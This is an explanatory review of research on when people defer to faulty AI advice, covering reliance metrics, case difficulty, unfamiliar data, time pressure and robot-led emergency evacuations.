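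Small differences in which cases are counted can change an overreliance rate greatly, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. The figure rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

#### The reliance-accuracy framework

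Schoeffer and colleagues plot the share of advice that people follow against the accuracy of their final decisions. Their framework covers yes-or-no decisions in which the advice is visible from the start. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow 70% of its advice, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. People who can't tell good advice from bad should be right 58% of the time, because they would correctly accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the advice and correctly reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

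Calculating the 58% for every following rate produces a straight line, and the distance from that line has a simple relation to the identity:

final accuracy = accuracy without discernment − 2 × Cov(F, W).

If the overall following rate stays the same, each percentage point of covariance lowers accuracy by two points, because each additional followed error replaces a correct rejection and is matched by one more rejection of correct advice. If the worked example consisted of yes-or-no questions, final accuracy would be 60% in the top row, 62% in the middle and 64% at the bottom, all far below the AI's own 90%. People who override at random mostly reject correct advice, which is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of catching AI errors must also test leaving correct output alone.

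The framework also includes a quality score, Q, which runs from 0 for the worst possible accuracy at a given following rate to 1 for the best. Q is less suitable for comparing conditions because it can fall when people follow more advice, even if their discernment is unchanged. For example, with a 70% accurate AI, a person with no discernment scores 0.5 when following half of the advice and 0.3 when following 70% of it.

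#### Losses from the wrong amount of reliance and from the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same human and AI answers and always makes the best choice between them. They then require this decision-maker to follow the AI as often as the participants did. The resulting drop in performance is the reliance loss, caused by following the AI too often or too rarely. The remaining gap between the constrained decision-maker and the participants is the discrimination loss, caused by following the AI in the wrong cases.

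Applying this to an earlier experiment on law-school admission questions, they found that participants followed the AI more than was ideal, as the original researchers had suspected. But this excess reduced performance only a little. Most of the loss came from participants misjudging which questions to follow the AI on.

Analyzing several conditions together would count the reliance-error covariance as part of the discrimination loss. In the worked example, people follow 65% of the advice in every row, so the rows would have the same reliance loss and differ only in discrimination loss. People in the top row would seem worse at judging individual cases, when they actually relied on the AI too much in one condition and too little in the other. Calculating both losses separately for each condition avoids this confusion.

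#### Signal detection and trust sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, makes a similar separation. Wrong advice is the signal, so rejecting it is a hit and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm. The measure d′ (d-prime) is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after each is converted to a position on the normal curve. It is zero for someone who can't tell correct advice from wrong advice. A separate measure, the criterion, describes how readily the person rejects advice of any kind.

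In the hotel-review experiment, the average RAIR and RSR imply a d′ of about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them, both very low. A fall in d′ in unfamiliar conditions would mean that people have become worse at recognising errors, while a shift in the criterion would mean that they have become more trusting or more suspicious in general. People ought to be more suspicious where errors are more frequent, as long as their own judgement remains reliable.

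Trust sensitivity is the extent to which a person's trust changes when the system's accuracy changes. Questionnaires can measure trust directly, but a measure of behaviour is more relevant to deference. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) proposes plotting how often people rely on an AI against how often it is correct. If the line slopes upwards, people rely on the AI more where it is more accurate, and the reliance-error covariance is negative. If it slopes downwards, deference rises as accuracy falls. When the relation is a straight line, the slope doesn't depend on how common each condition is, so it is easier to compare between studies than the covariance.

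### A stress test for unreliable advice

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, November 2026) presents a framework for measuring how people's performance changes when an AI becomes unreliable. It compares each person's decisions after a change in the AI's quality, or after a piece of wrong advice, with their performance beforehand. The paper reanalyses five public datasets with 1,074 participants in total.

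One dataset comes from an experiment in which participants made 30 chess decisions with an AI whose accuracy was deliberately changed after the 20th, from 80% to 20% in one group and from 20% to 80% in the other. In the group whose AI got worse, the success rate was 69.6% over the ten decisions before the change, fell to 20.8% over the next five, and rose to 32.8% over the last five. About 8% of the participants included in the individual analysis regained nine-tenths of their earlier performance. The group's first answers, given before participants saw the advice, showed no comparable drop, so the advice caused the decline.

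A collapse like this can happen without a rise in deference. If people keep following the AI at the same rate while it makes more errors, they will follow more errors. The partial recovery suggests that participants began to follow the AI less, which would make the covariance between deference and error over time negative after a delay. However, Liu's scores measure only performance, so they can't separate the effect of the AI's error rate from the effect of people's response to it.

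The framework measures the effect of a single piece of wrong advice by comparing people's accuracy before and after they see it. In an art task, 244 people without special expertise made 24 judgements each, and the AI was wrong on five. Accuracy on those five fell from 51.2% to 34.0%. In a similar dermatology task, the corresponding fall was from 51.0% to 43.9% among 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience in the field. The dermatology group was much less willing to change its mind. Its average RAIR was 10.0%, compared with 30.6% for art, and its average RSR was 85.1%, compared with 66.6%.

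Together, the two measures suggest that the dermatology participants resisted the AI's advice with little regard to whether it was right. They abandoned a correct answer in about 15% of cases when the AI was wrong, and corrected a wrong answer in only 10% when it was right. The art participants hardly distinguished right advice from wrong either. Those who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 cases with correct advice (a correlation of −0.42), as one would expect if some people were more stubborn than others.

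Two further datasets show why accuracy after advice needs to be compared with earlier performance. In a trip-planning task with 258 participants, accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across six combinations of complexity and uncertainty. Most of this variation was already present in participants' first answers, and wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average. The apparent effect of complexity on people's vulnerability to wrong advice was no longer clear after Liu adjusted for those first answers. In a logical-reasoning task with 249 participants, a tutorial reduced errors in self-assessment by about a third among people who had misjudged their own ability, but it did not measurably change participants' performance when the advice was wrong.

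### Too few errors and missing cases

Accurate systems are hard to study because they make few mistakes. At the error rates from the worked example, an experiment with 200 routine and 200 unfamiliar cases would contain about ten wrong answers on the routine cases and 60 on the unfamiliar ones. If one person follows six of the ten routine errors, their true following rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. Recruiting a thousand more people would give a better average for those ten cases, but an obvious blunder in one of them would still affect that average because everyone would see it.

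In the stress-test datasets, participants in the art and dermatology tasks were right at first on about half of the five cases with wrong advice, so each person had only two or three chances to abandon a correct answer. A face-matching experiment on time pressure was also inconclusive because it had too few errors in each condition. The experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis had 309 participants on average, so having too few varied cases is often a bigger problem than having too few participants. Raees and Papangelis also note that researchers often don't measure task difficulty.

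Researchers can include extra cases on which the real model fails and correct for the higher error rate in the analysis. But participants may notice that the AI is often wrong and become more careful than they would be at work. Keeping the natural error rate avoids this but requires many more cases.

Comparing only two conditions gives weak evidence of a link, because the following rate and the error rate almost always move either together or in opposite directions, and chance alone would make them move together about half the time. Testing several levels of difficulty, or repeating the same comparison with different tasks and models, gives much better evidence. Choosing the conditions in advance also stops researchers from picking the pair that shows the largest effect.

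Records from real workplaces contain far more decisions, but they lack much of the data needed for the calculation. They seldom include an unaided first judgement. If staff choose when to consult the AI, the log may cover only the cases they found hard. Whether the correct answer becomes known may also depend on the decision. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Staff may discover an AI error because someone refused to follow it, while an accepted error goes unnoticed. The log would then make people look better at catching errors than they are. Databases of AI failures, like the collection of satnav incidents, have the opposite bias because they omit the errors people caught.

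An organisation could reduce these gaps by hiding the advice on a random sample of cases and having independent experts check a random sample of accepted advice. Sometimes an accident makes the comparison possible, as when a software fault at a child-welfare agency caused staff to see wrong risk scores on some cases.

Conversations with language models are harder to fit into these designs. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that a user may accept one claim in a reply, reject another and adopt the model's framing of the problem without noticing. There may be no single moment of decision and no agreed correct answer. They suggest tracking which parts of a reply people adopt, how their positions change from turn to turn and whether they check the sources. Estimating the reliance-error covariance from such data still requires judging which of the adopted claims were wrong and finding out what the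 user would have believed without the conversation.

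## Do people follow wrong advice more on hard or unfamiliar cases?

People agree with an AI's mistakes far more often on hard cases than on easy ones, but they also make many of the same mistakes when working alone. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, collected answers both with and without the AI, which makes it possible to separate the AI's influence from mistakes people would have made anyway. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple statistical model, which was right on 89% of biographies in testing, gave its answer above the text. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that answer.

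The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the model had misclassified. Each participant judged nine of them without the AI and the other five with it. Participants also judged 14 biographies that the model had classified correctly, which raised the AI accuracy they experienced to 74%. They did not learn this figure or whether their own answers were right. They earned a penny for each correct answer.

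The researchers scored a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it when they worked alone. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8.

The score is 0 when everyone chooses the same profession and 1 when the answers spread evenly over all five. A biography on which 60% of people agree scores 0.5. The score reflects how hard it is to choose an answer, so a biography counts as easy even if nearly everyone chooses the same wrong profession.

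Participants were much more likely to agree with the model's wrong answers as difficulty rose. Each 0.1 increase in difficulty multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.9. The table gives the percentages for a typical participant, calculated from the paper's statistical models.

| Difficulty | Chose the AI's wrong answer without seeing it | Chose it after seeing the advice | Chose it after seeing the advice and highlights |
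|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3 biographies) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8 biographies) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3 biographies) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

People who saw advice without highlights gave the AI's wrong answer 53 percentage points more often on hard biographies than on easy ones. Without any advice, the gap was 47 points. Advice added 17 points on easy biographies and 22 on hard ones, so most of the gap came from mistakes people would have made without it.

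However, the 22 points on hard biographies came from a smaller group, because about half the participants would have chosen the AI's answer without the advice. Assuming the advice drove nobody away from the AI's answer, it changed the minds of about 18% of those who would otherwise have disagreed on easy biographies, 29% on medium ones and 46% on hard ones. These figures are the closest the experiment comes to a following rate, and they increase with difficulty. Measured in odds, though, the advice had a bigger effect on easy biographies, where it multiplied the odds of agreement by 6.4, than on hard ones, where it multiplied them by 2.6.

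The study used only three easy and three hard biographies, so one unusual text could also affect the result. One of the hard biographies describes a woman with a psychology degree who was a professor at Harvard for ten years. The dataset labels her a psychologist, but many careful readers would agree with the model's answer, "professor".

The model was wrong on all 14 of these biographies, so the experiment also can't show whether deference rises with the AI's error rate. The researchers didn't analyse how often people followed the model's correct answers, so the results can't show whether people were worse at telling right advice from wrong on hard biographies.

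### Why explanations helped only on easy cases

The highlights reduced agreement with wrong answers from 21% to 13% on easy biographies, but did not reduce it on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the variation in this effect with difficulty was statistically significant across all 14 biographies, although the differences within each of the three groups were not. They suggest that people can use an explanation to check an AI only when they already have a good idea of the answer. For example, the easiest biography described an elementary-school teacher, whom the model misclassified as a professor. Readers who recognize this error can see from the highlights which words led to it, but those who can't decide between two professions learn only which words most influenced the model's answer.

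In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, highlights helped on the hardest mazes, where people could see whether a route crossed a wall. A highlighted word, however, doesn't show whether the conclusion drawn from it is right.

Participants followed some wrong advice even on biographies that almost everyone classified correctly on their own. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) studied 175 adults who compared crowd sizes and identified similar-looking animals. They trusted incorrect recommendations even on tasks that they usually got right, and even when the system indicated that it wasn't confident. People therefore sometimes rely too much on advice in easy cases, though they may do so more in hard ones.

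### When a model meets cases unlike its training data

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, let the AI's accuracy vary naturally by training real models on one kind of case and testing them on another. In one task, the AI predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in a second, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The models for both tasks were trained on defendants in their mid-twenties or older, and the unfamiliar cases were younger defendants. In a third task, a model trained on longer biographies also had to identify people's professions from biographies of under 281 characters.

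For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 people online, and each person judged ten cases that were familiar to the model and ten that were unfamiliar to it. All three models were less accurate on the unfamiliar cases, and their advantage over people working alone shrank or disappeared.

| Task | AI accuracy, familiar to unfamiliar | People alone, familiar to unfamiliar | AI advantage, familiar to unfamiliar |
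|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 68.4% to 55.0% | 60.9% to 55.9% | +7.5 to −0.9 points |
| Reoffending | 65.5% to 56.1% | 60.0% to 54.5% | +5.5 to +1.6 points |
| Professions | 84.1% to 76.6% | 63.5% to 68.4% | +20.6 to +8.2 points |

In the pretrial task, participants agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on younger defendants than on older ones, and the drop was similar in the reoffending task. This looks like evidence that people become warier when the AI is less accurate. If familiar and unfamiliar cases were equally common, and people followed the AI ten points less often on unfamiliar cases while it erred 13 points more often, the covariance between reliance and error would be about −0.3 percentage points. In the profession task, agreement instead rose slightly on short biographies, by less than four points and usually by less than two.

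But the researchers divided participants into six groups with different kinds of help, and only three groups, half the participants, saw the AI's predictions on the cases they were judging. In the pretrial task, agreement with the AI fell significantly in all six groups, including one that had no AI help at any point. Distrust of the AI's advice can't explain the drop in that group, because its members never saw any. Their own judgements matched the model's less often when the defendant was young.

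Some of this fall in agreement would happen whenever people and AI both become less accurate. If their errors on these yes-or-no questions had been unrelated, the lower accuracies would have reduced agreement by about three points. The rest of the fall means people's answers and the model's were more alike on older defendants, perhaps because both relied on the same obvious facts, such as a long criminal record.

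The reoffending task hints at the opposite, that people may have deferred more to the model on unfamiliar cases. Agreement with the model fell significantly on younger defendants in all three groups that saw no predictions, but in only one of the three groups that did. This fits better with predictions drawing people towards the model on young defendants, and so offsetting part of the fall, than with predictions making people warier, which should have made the fall larger. This evidence is weak because the researchers didn't test whether the fall differed between the groups, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another may differ only by chance.

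For the profession task, Liu and colleagues suggest that people feel confident about recognising professions but may turn to the AI when a biography is too short to make the profession clear. This is plausible, but people working alone were more accurate on the short biographies, so they would match more of the AI's correct answers without relying on it, as the group with no AI help did. Overall agreement rose significantly only in the group that saw the AI's predictions with fixed highlights, so deference may also have increased slightly. Any such increase would have been sensible on average, since the AI was still eight points more accurate than people working alone.

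#### Whether a case feels unfamiliar

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, examined covariate shift, a similar change in the data. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, people relied on the AI more in out-of-distribution cases because they thought their own performance was worse there. This result agrees with Lee and Moray's account of trust and self-confidence, and it is the clearest support in this group of studies for a link between unfamiliar cases and greater reliance. Whether the increase was a mistake depends on how the AI's accuracy compared with people's own in those cases.

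The defendants in the experiments by Liu and colleagues may not have had this effect on self-confidence. Participants saw the same seven kinds of facts about every defendant, including age, race and previous crimes. A 22-year-old was outside the model's training data but would not seem unusual to participants. They were less accurate on younger defendants but had little reason to notice. People probably turn to an AI more on unfamiliar cases only if the cases seem unfamiliar to them.

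### How people judge an AI without feedback

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people who don't know an AI's accuracy decide how far to trust it based on its agreement with their own confident answers. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. For each prediction, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own.

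People in a pilot study had answered the first 20 cases confidently. The researchers created three models that were each right on 70% of these cases but matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. All three models then gave identical advice on ten cases on which people lacked confidence. Participants whose model had agreed with them most in the first stage were more likely to adopt its answers in the second. They also agreed with it more often when it was wrong.

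People formed an impression of the AI on cases that seemed clear and applied it to cases they couldn't judge. The impression was also unreliable, because people can be confident and wrong. The majority was wrong on six of the 20 "clear" cases, and the model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes. Participants still thought it was more accurate than the equally accurate models that disagreed with them.

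*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) reports that people rated decision aids with human-like errors as more useful, accurate and predictable than aids with the opposite pattern of errors, even after controlling for the aids' actual accuracy. An AI with human-like errors tends to fail on cases where people also struggle, so its users are less likely to catch the failures. Those same human-like errors may also lead users to trust it more.

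In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants then relied more on the model if they were told 80%, and how often it had agreed with them no longer made a clear difference. But people can't tell from an overall figure how accurate a model is on a particular kind of case. A user who hears that an AI is right 80% of the time may reasonably expect the same on unfamiliar cases, even if it is right on only 55% of them.

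In both experiments, the model was right on 70% of the second-stage cases, so neither shows what happens when accuracy falls in that stage. They do explain how a good record on routine cases could lead people to trust a model on other cases where they shouldn't. Seeing a model fail on clear cases might partly protect people from this. In a third experiment, people relied on the model less if it had disagreed with them on some cases where they were confident, but only if it had agreed with them on other such cases.

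#### Learning from errors on easy and hard tasks

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested what people learn from seeing where an AI fails. The study showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward for each diagram it drew correctly. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think a chance is worth.

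The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, so people relied only slightly less on a tool that had failed more often. If they had expected the tool's error rate to stay the same and had cared only about average winnings, a chance would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, compared with 6 cents in the bids. Success also depended on how well participants described the diagrams, which would reduce the value of every chance, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

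Bids were slightly lower after the model failed on simple diagrams (23 cents) than after it failed on complex ones (25 cents), but this difference could be due to chance. The difference was clear only among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, and only after five errors. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more, because earlier research had found that people judge a model more harshly when it fails on something easy.

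These bids measure willingness to use a tool, not acceptance of its wrong answers. If people had learned where the tool was weak, those who saw it fail on complex diagrams should have bid less for complex diagrams and more for simple ones, but the reported averages combine the two and would hide this. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the number of visible errors, though it leaves open whether they rely on the tool less where it is weak.

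### Call workers and a faulty risk score

The best evidence that people can resist an AI's errors comes from call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

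The county later found that some of the tool's inputs were wrong because database searches had incorrectly returned zeros for parts of families' records. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw up to December 2017 with recalculated ones.

Workers often did not act on the faulty scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake. They were better at resisting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Overestimated scores made a clear difference to their decisions only in the highest-risk group.

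The investigation outcomes suggest that the workers' choices were sound. In the same 11-to-15 range, more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers had information that the score did not reflect. They heard the caller's account and could look up the county's original records, which contained the correct values even when the tool had used zeros. They had time to read these records, and they had done the job before the tool existed. The tool didn't explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault but might also have discouraged workers from opening the records.

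Workers could have produced much the same figures without noticing that any score was wrong, by ignoring the tool and judging each case from the call and the records. There is some evidence that the tool affected decisions. Before it was introduced, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But among the cases that should have been labelled mandatory, they investigated roughly the same share whatever score was displayed. If the displayed score had caused the whole increase, we would expect them to have investigated a smaller share of the cases with low displayed scores. It is therefore hard to say how much they relied on the score.

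The recalculated scores are also predictions, so an "error" here means a score that differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right data. The study can't show how workers responded when the tool had the right data and still gave a family the wrong score, a mistake that may be harder to notice.

### Why the results point in different directions

The results conflict partly because the studies measure how often people agree with the AI, including when they would have given the same answer unaided. Accounting for people's unaided answers leaves little evidence in the defendant results that people grow warier outside a model's training data. It also weakens the biography results, but people who would have answered differently still seem to have deferred to the AI more often on hard cases.

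People's other sources of information also mattered. Readers of the biographies had only the text the model saw, so an ambiguous biography was hard for both. The call workers had the caller's account and the correct records, so the fault that made the tool wrong about families did not make those families' circumstances less clear to the workers.

These comparisons suggest that people defer more to wrong advice when a case is hard for both them and the AI, they feel unsure, and they have no independent evidence to check. They may not defer more when the case is hard only for the AI. This is an inference from studies that also differed in many other ways. For example, the call workers were professionals making decisions about children, while the biography readers earned a penny for each correct answer.

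The call workers' experience may also have been essential to resisting the tool's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who joined after the tool arrived would resist those errors as well as experienced workers did, since the newer staff would never have learned to interpret the records without a score. If not, the office could become more vulnerable to faulty scores as experienced workers left, even if the tool and the records stayed the same.

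## Do time pressure and danger increase deference to faulty advice?

The call workers in Allegheny County could open a family's records and take time over a doubtful score. Neither a border guard with a long queue nor an office worker in a smoke-filled corridor can do that. Time pressure and danger could cause harm in three ways. People could follow all advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. They could become worse at noticing which advice is wrong. Or they could follow wrong advice as often as before, with each error doing more damage.

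Experiments on stress rarely let the AI's accuracy vary with it, so they show only how stress changes people's behaviour.

### Following more advice when time is short

Passport officers work to target times, reportedly 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After it disappeared, participants answered, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The system was right on 92.3% of pairs, and the researchers told participants this. The figures in this table for accuracy before advice are calculated from the paper's averages.

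| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Pairs on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces only briefly, and nearly all the changes were towards the system's verdict. But their first answers were also wrong more often, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right and had more chances to switch. The published figures imply that when people disagreed with the system, they switched to its verdict about half the time after viewing a face for 2 or 5 seconds, and about 46% of the time after 10 seconds. At least half of the extra switching therefore came from the extra disagreements, and people with less viewing time were only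 slightly more likely to switch when they disagreed.

Deferring more was also the right response, because the AI's advantage grew from about 25 percentage points to about 30 as viewing time fell from 10 seconds to 2. Even then, people scored far below the 92.3% they would have reached by accepting every verdict.

Experts using a real AI model also seem to have relied on it more under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images unaided and, after a two-week break, judged them again with the model's estimates shown. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many came from datasets unlike the one it was trained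 on.

The researchers scored reliance from 0, for an expert who kept the original estimate, to 1, for one who adopted the model's. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. However, the score counts movement in either direction. An expert who first estimated 30%, saw the model's estimate of 50% and then answered 20% would score 0.25, despite moving away from the advice. If the countdown made estimates more erratic, the score could rise without any increase in reliance.

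A second analysis, which does take direction into account, supports the same conclusion. It estimated how much weight the experts gave to the model and to their own first estimates in their final answers. The weight on the model rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. No control group judged the images twice unaided, so some of this shift may come from experts correcting themselves.

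The effect of a deadline can also depend on when the advice appears. In an experiment from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024), 316 people solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation before answering, some saw them only after giving a first answer, some had no help and some had a mixture. Half of the experiment was timed. Under time pressure, people overrelied on the AI more and answered faster when the recommendation came first than with the other arrangements. The researchers did not see this pattern without time pressure.

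An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. The timer changed how people behaved when they first encountered it, but their behaviour stayed much the same after it was removed. A person who gets used to accepting advice during a rush may keep accepting it when the rush is over. That would raise overreliance in both conditions and make the difference between them look small.

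#### When pressure reduces use of an aid

Studies disagree on how time pressure affects reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied on automation more under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues (2023) in which time pressure sometimes increased reliance and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began.

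The stage at which people are rushed probably matters, because advice helps only if they have time to use it. People who have to rush a first judgement have reason to doubt it and may welcome a second opinion, but those rushed after the advice arrives may keep their first answer because reconsidering takes too long, much as a busy clinician may dismiss an alert unread. The conditions in the face-matching experiment were close to ideal for increasing reliance, because the time limit applied only to looking at the photographs. It made people's own evidence worse but left them free to think about the system's answer.

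### Noticing errors under pressure

Greater reliance does little harm if people still catch the AI's mistakes. Hua and colleagues tested whether people did so, using six pairs of faces for which their simulated system gave the wrong answer. The real recognition network behind that system had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers created the errors by reversing its answer on pairs that had been relatively close calls. Each block of 26 pairs contained two errors, one for photographs of the same person and one for photographs of different people.

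When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level after 2 seconds of viewing, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10 seconds. Because the only possible answers were "same" and "different", these figures are close to the share of correct first answers that people abandoned. When the system was right, by contrast, people whose first answer was wrong switched to its answer about half the time, both after 2 seconds of viewing and after 10.

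Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that time pressure made people worse at telling good advice from bad. They gave way to right advice about 17 percentage points more often than to wrong advice when they had 10 seconds, but only about 6 points more often when they had 2 seconds. That would be more worrying than a general increase in deference, because a hurried overseer would add less protection even if the overall rate of following advice hardly changed.

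But the researchers' own test found no significant interaction between time pressure and the effect of wrong advice, although they had predicted that people would accept more errors under greater pressure. With only two errors per block, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect or produced this pattern by chance. An earlier version with an easier face-matching test gave results in the predicted direction, but they were not significant either.

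People's doubts about their own answers had a clearer effect on whether they switched. Those who called their first answer a guess switched to the system's verdict on 30% of pairs where it was right and 33% where it was wrong. Those who were "definitely" sure switched on 6.7% of pairs in both cases. A shorter look at the faces reduces accuracy, and if it also makes people less sure of themselves, they will become more open to both right and wrong advice.

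People may also defer more under time pressure because they check less. Hua and colleagues cite a study of a medical search task in which people with an automated aid examined X-rays less when time pressure was higher. The aid was highly reliable and offset the drop in performance that time pressure otherwise caused. With a less reliable aid, people could miss the evidence they needed to correct it in the parts of the image they skipped.

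In the pathology experiment, experts accepted no more of the model's errors under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it placed the sample on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the level that one method of DNA sequencing requires. They counted an error as accepted if the expert had been right alone, the model was wrong, and the expert's aided estimate was also wrong. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it.

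This rate is a share of all judgements, including those where the model was right or the expert was already wrong. The experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown, so they may have had fewer correct judgements to abandon. If so, the same count of 19 could mean that they abandoned correct judgements at a slightly higher rate. Nineteen cases are also too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

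### The same number of errors, but larger ones

The countdown may have made these errors larger, though it did not make them more frequent. The experts' final estimates missed the true value by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 cases without the countdown and 27.8 points in the 19 cases with it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that experts under time pressure moved closer to the model's wrong estimate, which fits the rise in the experts' reliance scores.

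The difference could well be due to chance, because the individual errors varied widely (the standard deviations were 17 and 21 points) and the researchers reported only descriptive statistics for them. A larger error also doesn't always do more harm. If a sample really contains 20% tumour cells, estimates of 30% and 60% both put it over the threshold, and either could lead a laboratory to trust a false-negative genetic test. The larger error would do more harm mainly where someone might have rechecked a borderline figure.

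Across all the images, the countdown increased experts' errors less when they used the AI. The average error of experts working alone rose from 13.6 points to 15.3 under the countdown. With the AI, it rose from 11.7 to 12.2, which was not a significant increase. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would have good reason to give hurried pathologists the AI, even if it made a small number of their mistakes worse.

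### Following a robot out of a fire

Following faulty advice even once in a fire can be fatal, so it would do more harm there even if people followed it no more often than usual. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a Georgia Tech experiment in which volunteers followed a robot to a meeting room and then faced what seemed to be a real fire. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher. On the way, it led some volunteers into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

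When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to enter. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half of them had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. Because everyone followed, the result can't show whether seeing the robot perform badly made people less inclined to trust its directions.

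It is less clear that these people made a mistake, because the corridor they had come through was full of smoke and a building may well have another exit at the back. The researchers also did not compare the fire with a calm situation, so the result shows that people followed a faulty robot in an emergency, but not that the emergency caused this.

In smaller follow-up tests, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, the robot's faults were more obvious. An experimenter told several people that the robot had broken down, but they still followed it when the alarm sounded. In another version, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Most people did not leave the way they had come in, and some followed the robot's directions. According to the institute, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Robinette told R&D World that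 only three of the 42 left through the marked emergency exit.

A later experiment with more people had a similar following rate. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports that researchers set off a smoke alarm during sessions with 112 unsuspecting participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed. The robot led them on a longer walk but not into a fire, so this result is better evidence of people's willingness to follow than of their ability to reject dangerous advice.

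#### A virtual fire with a comparison group

Virtual reality lets researchers test obviously bad advice without putting anyone at risk. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual building that fills with smoke while bystanders collapse and a robot leads the participant away from clearly marked exits. In a second scenario, an armed attacker is in the building. In a University of California, Merced study published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, nearly three in five participants followed the robot into danger after it had lost its way and admitted its mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026).

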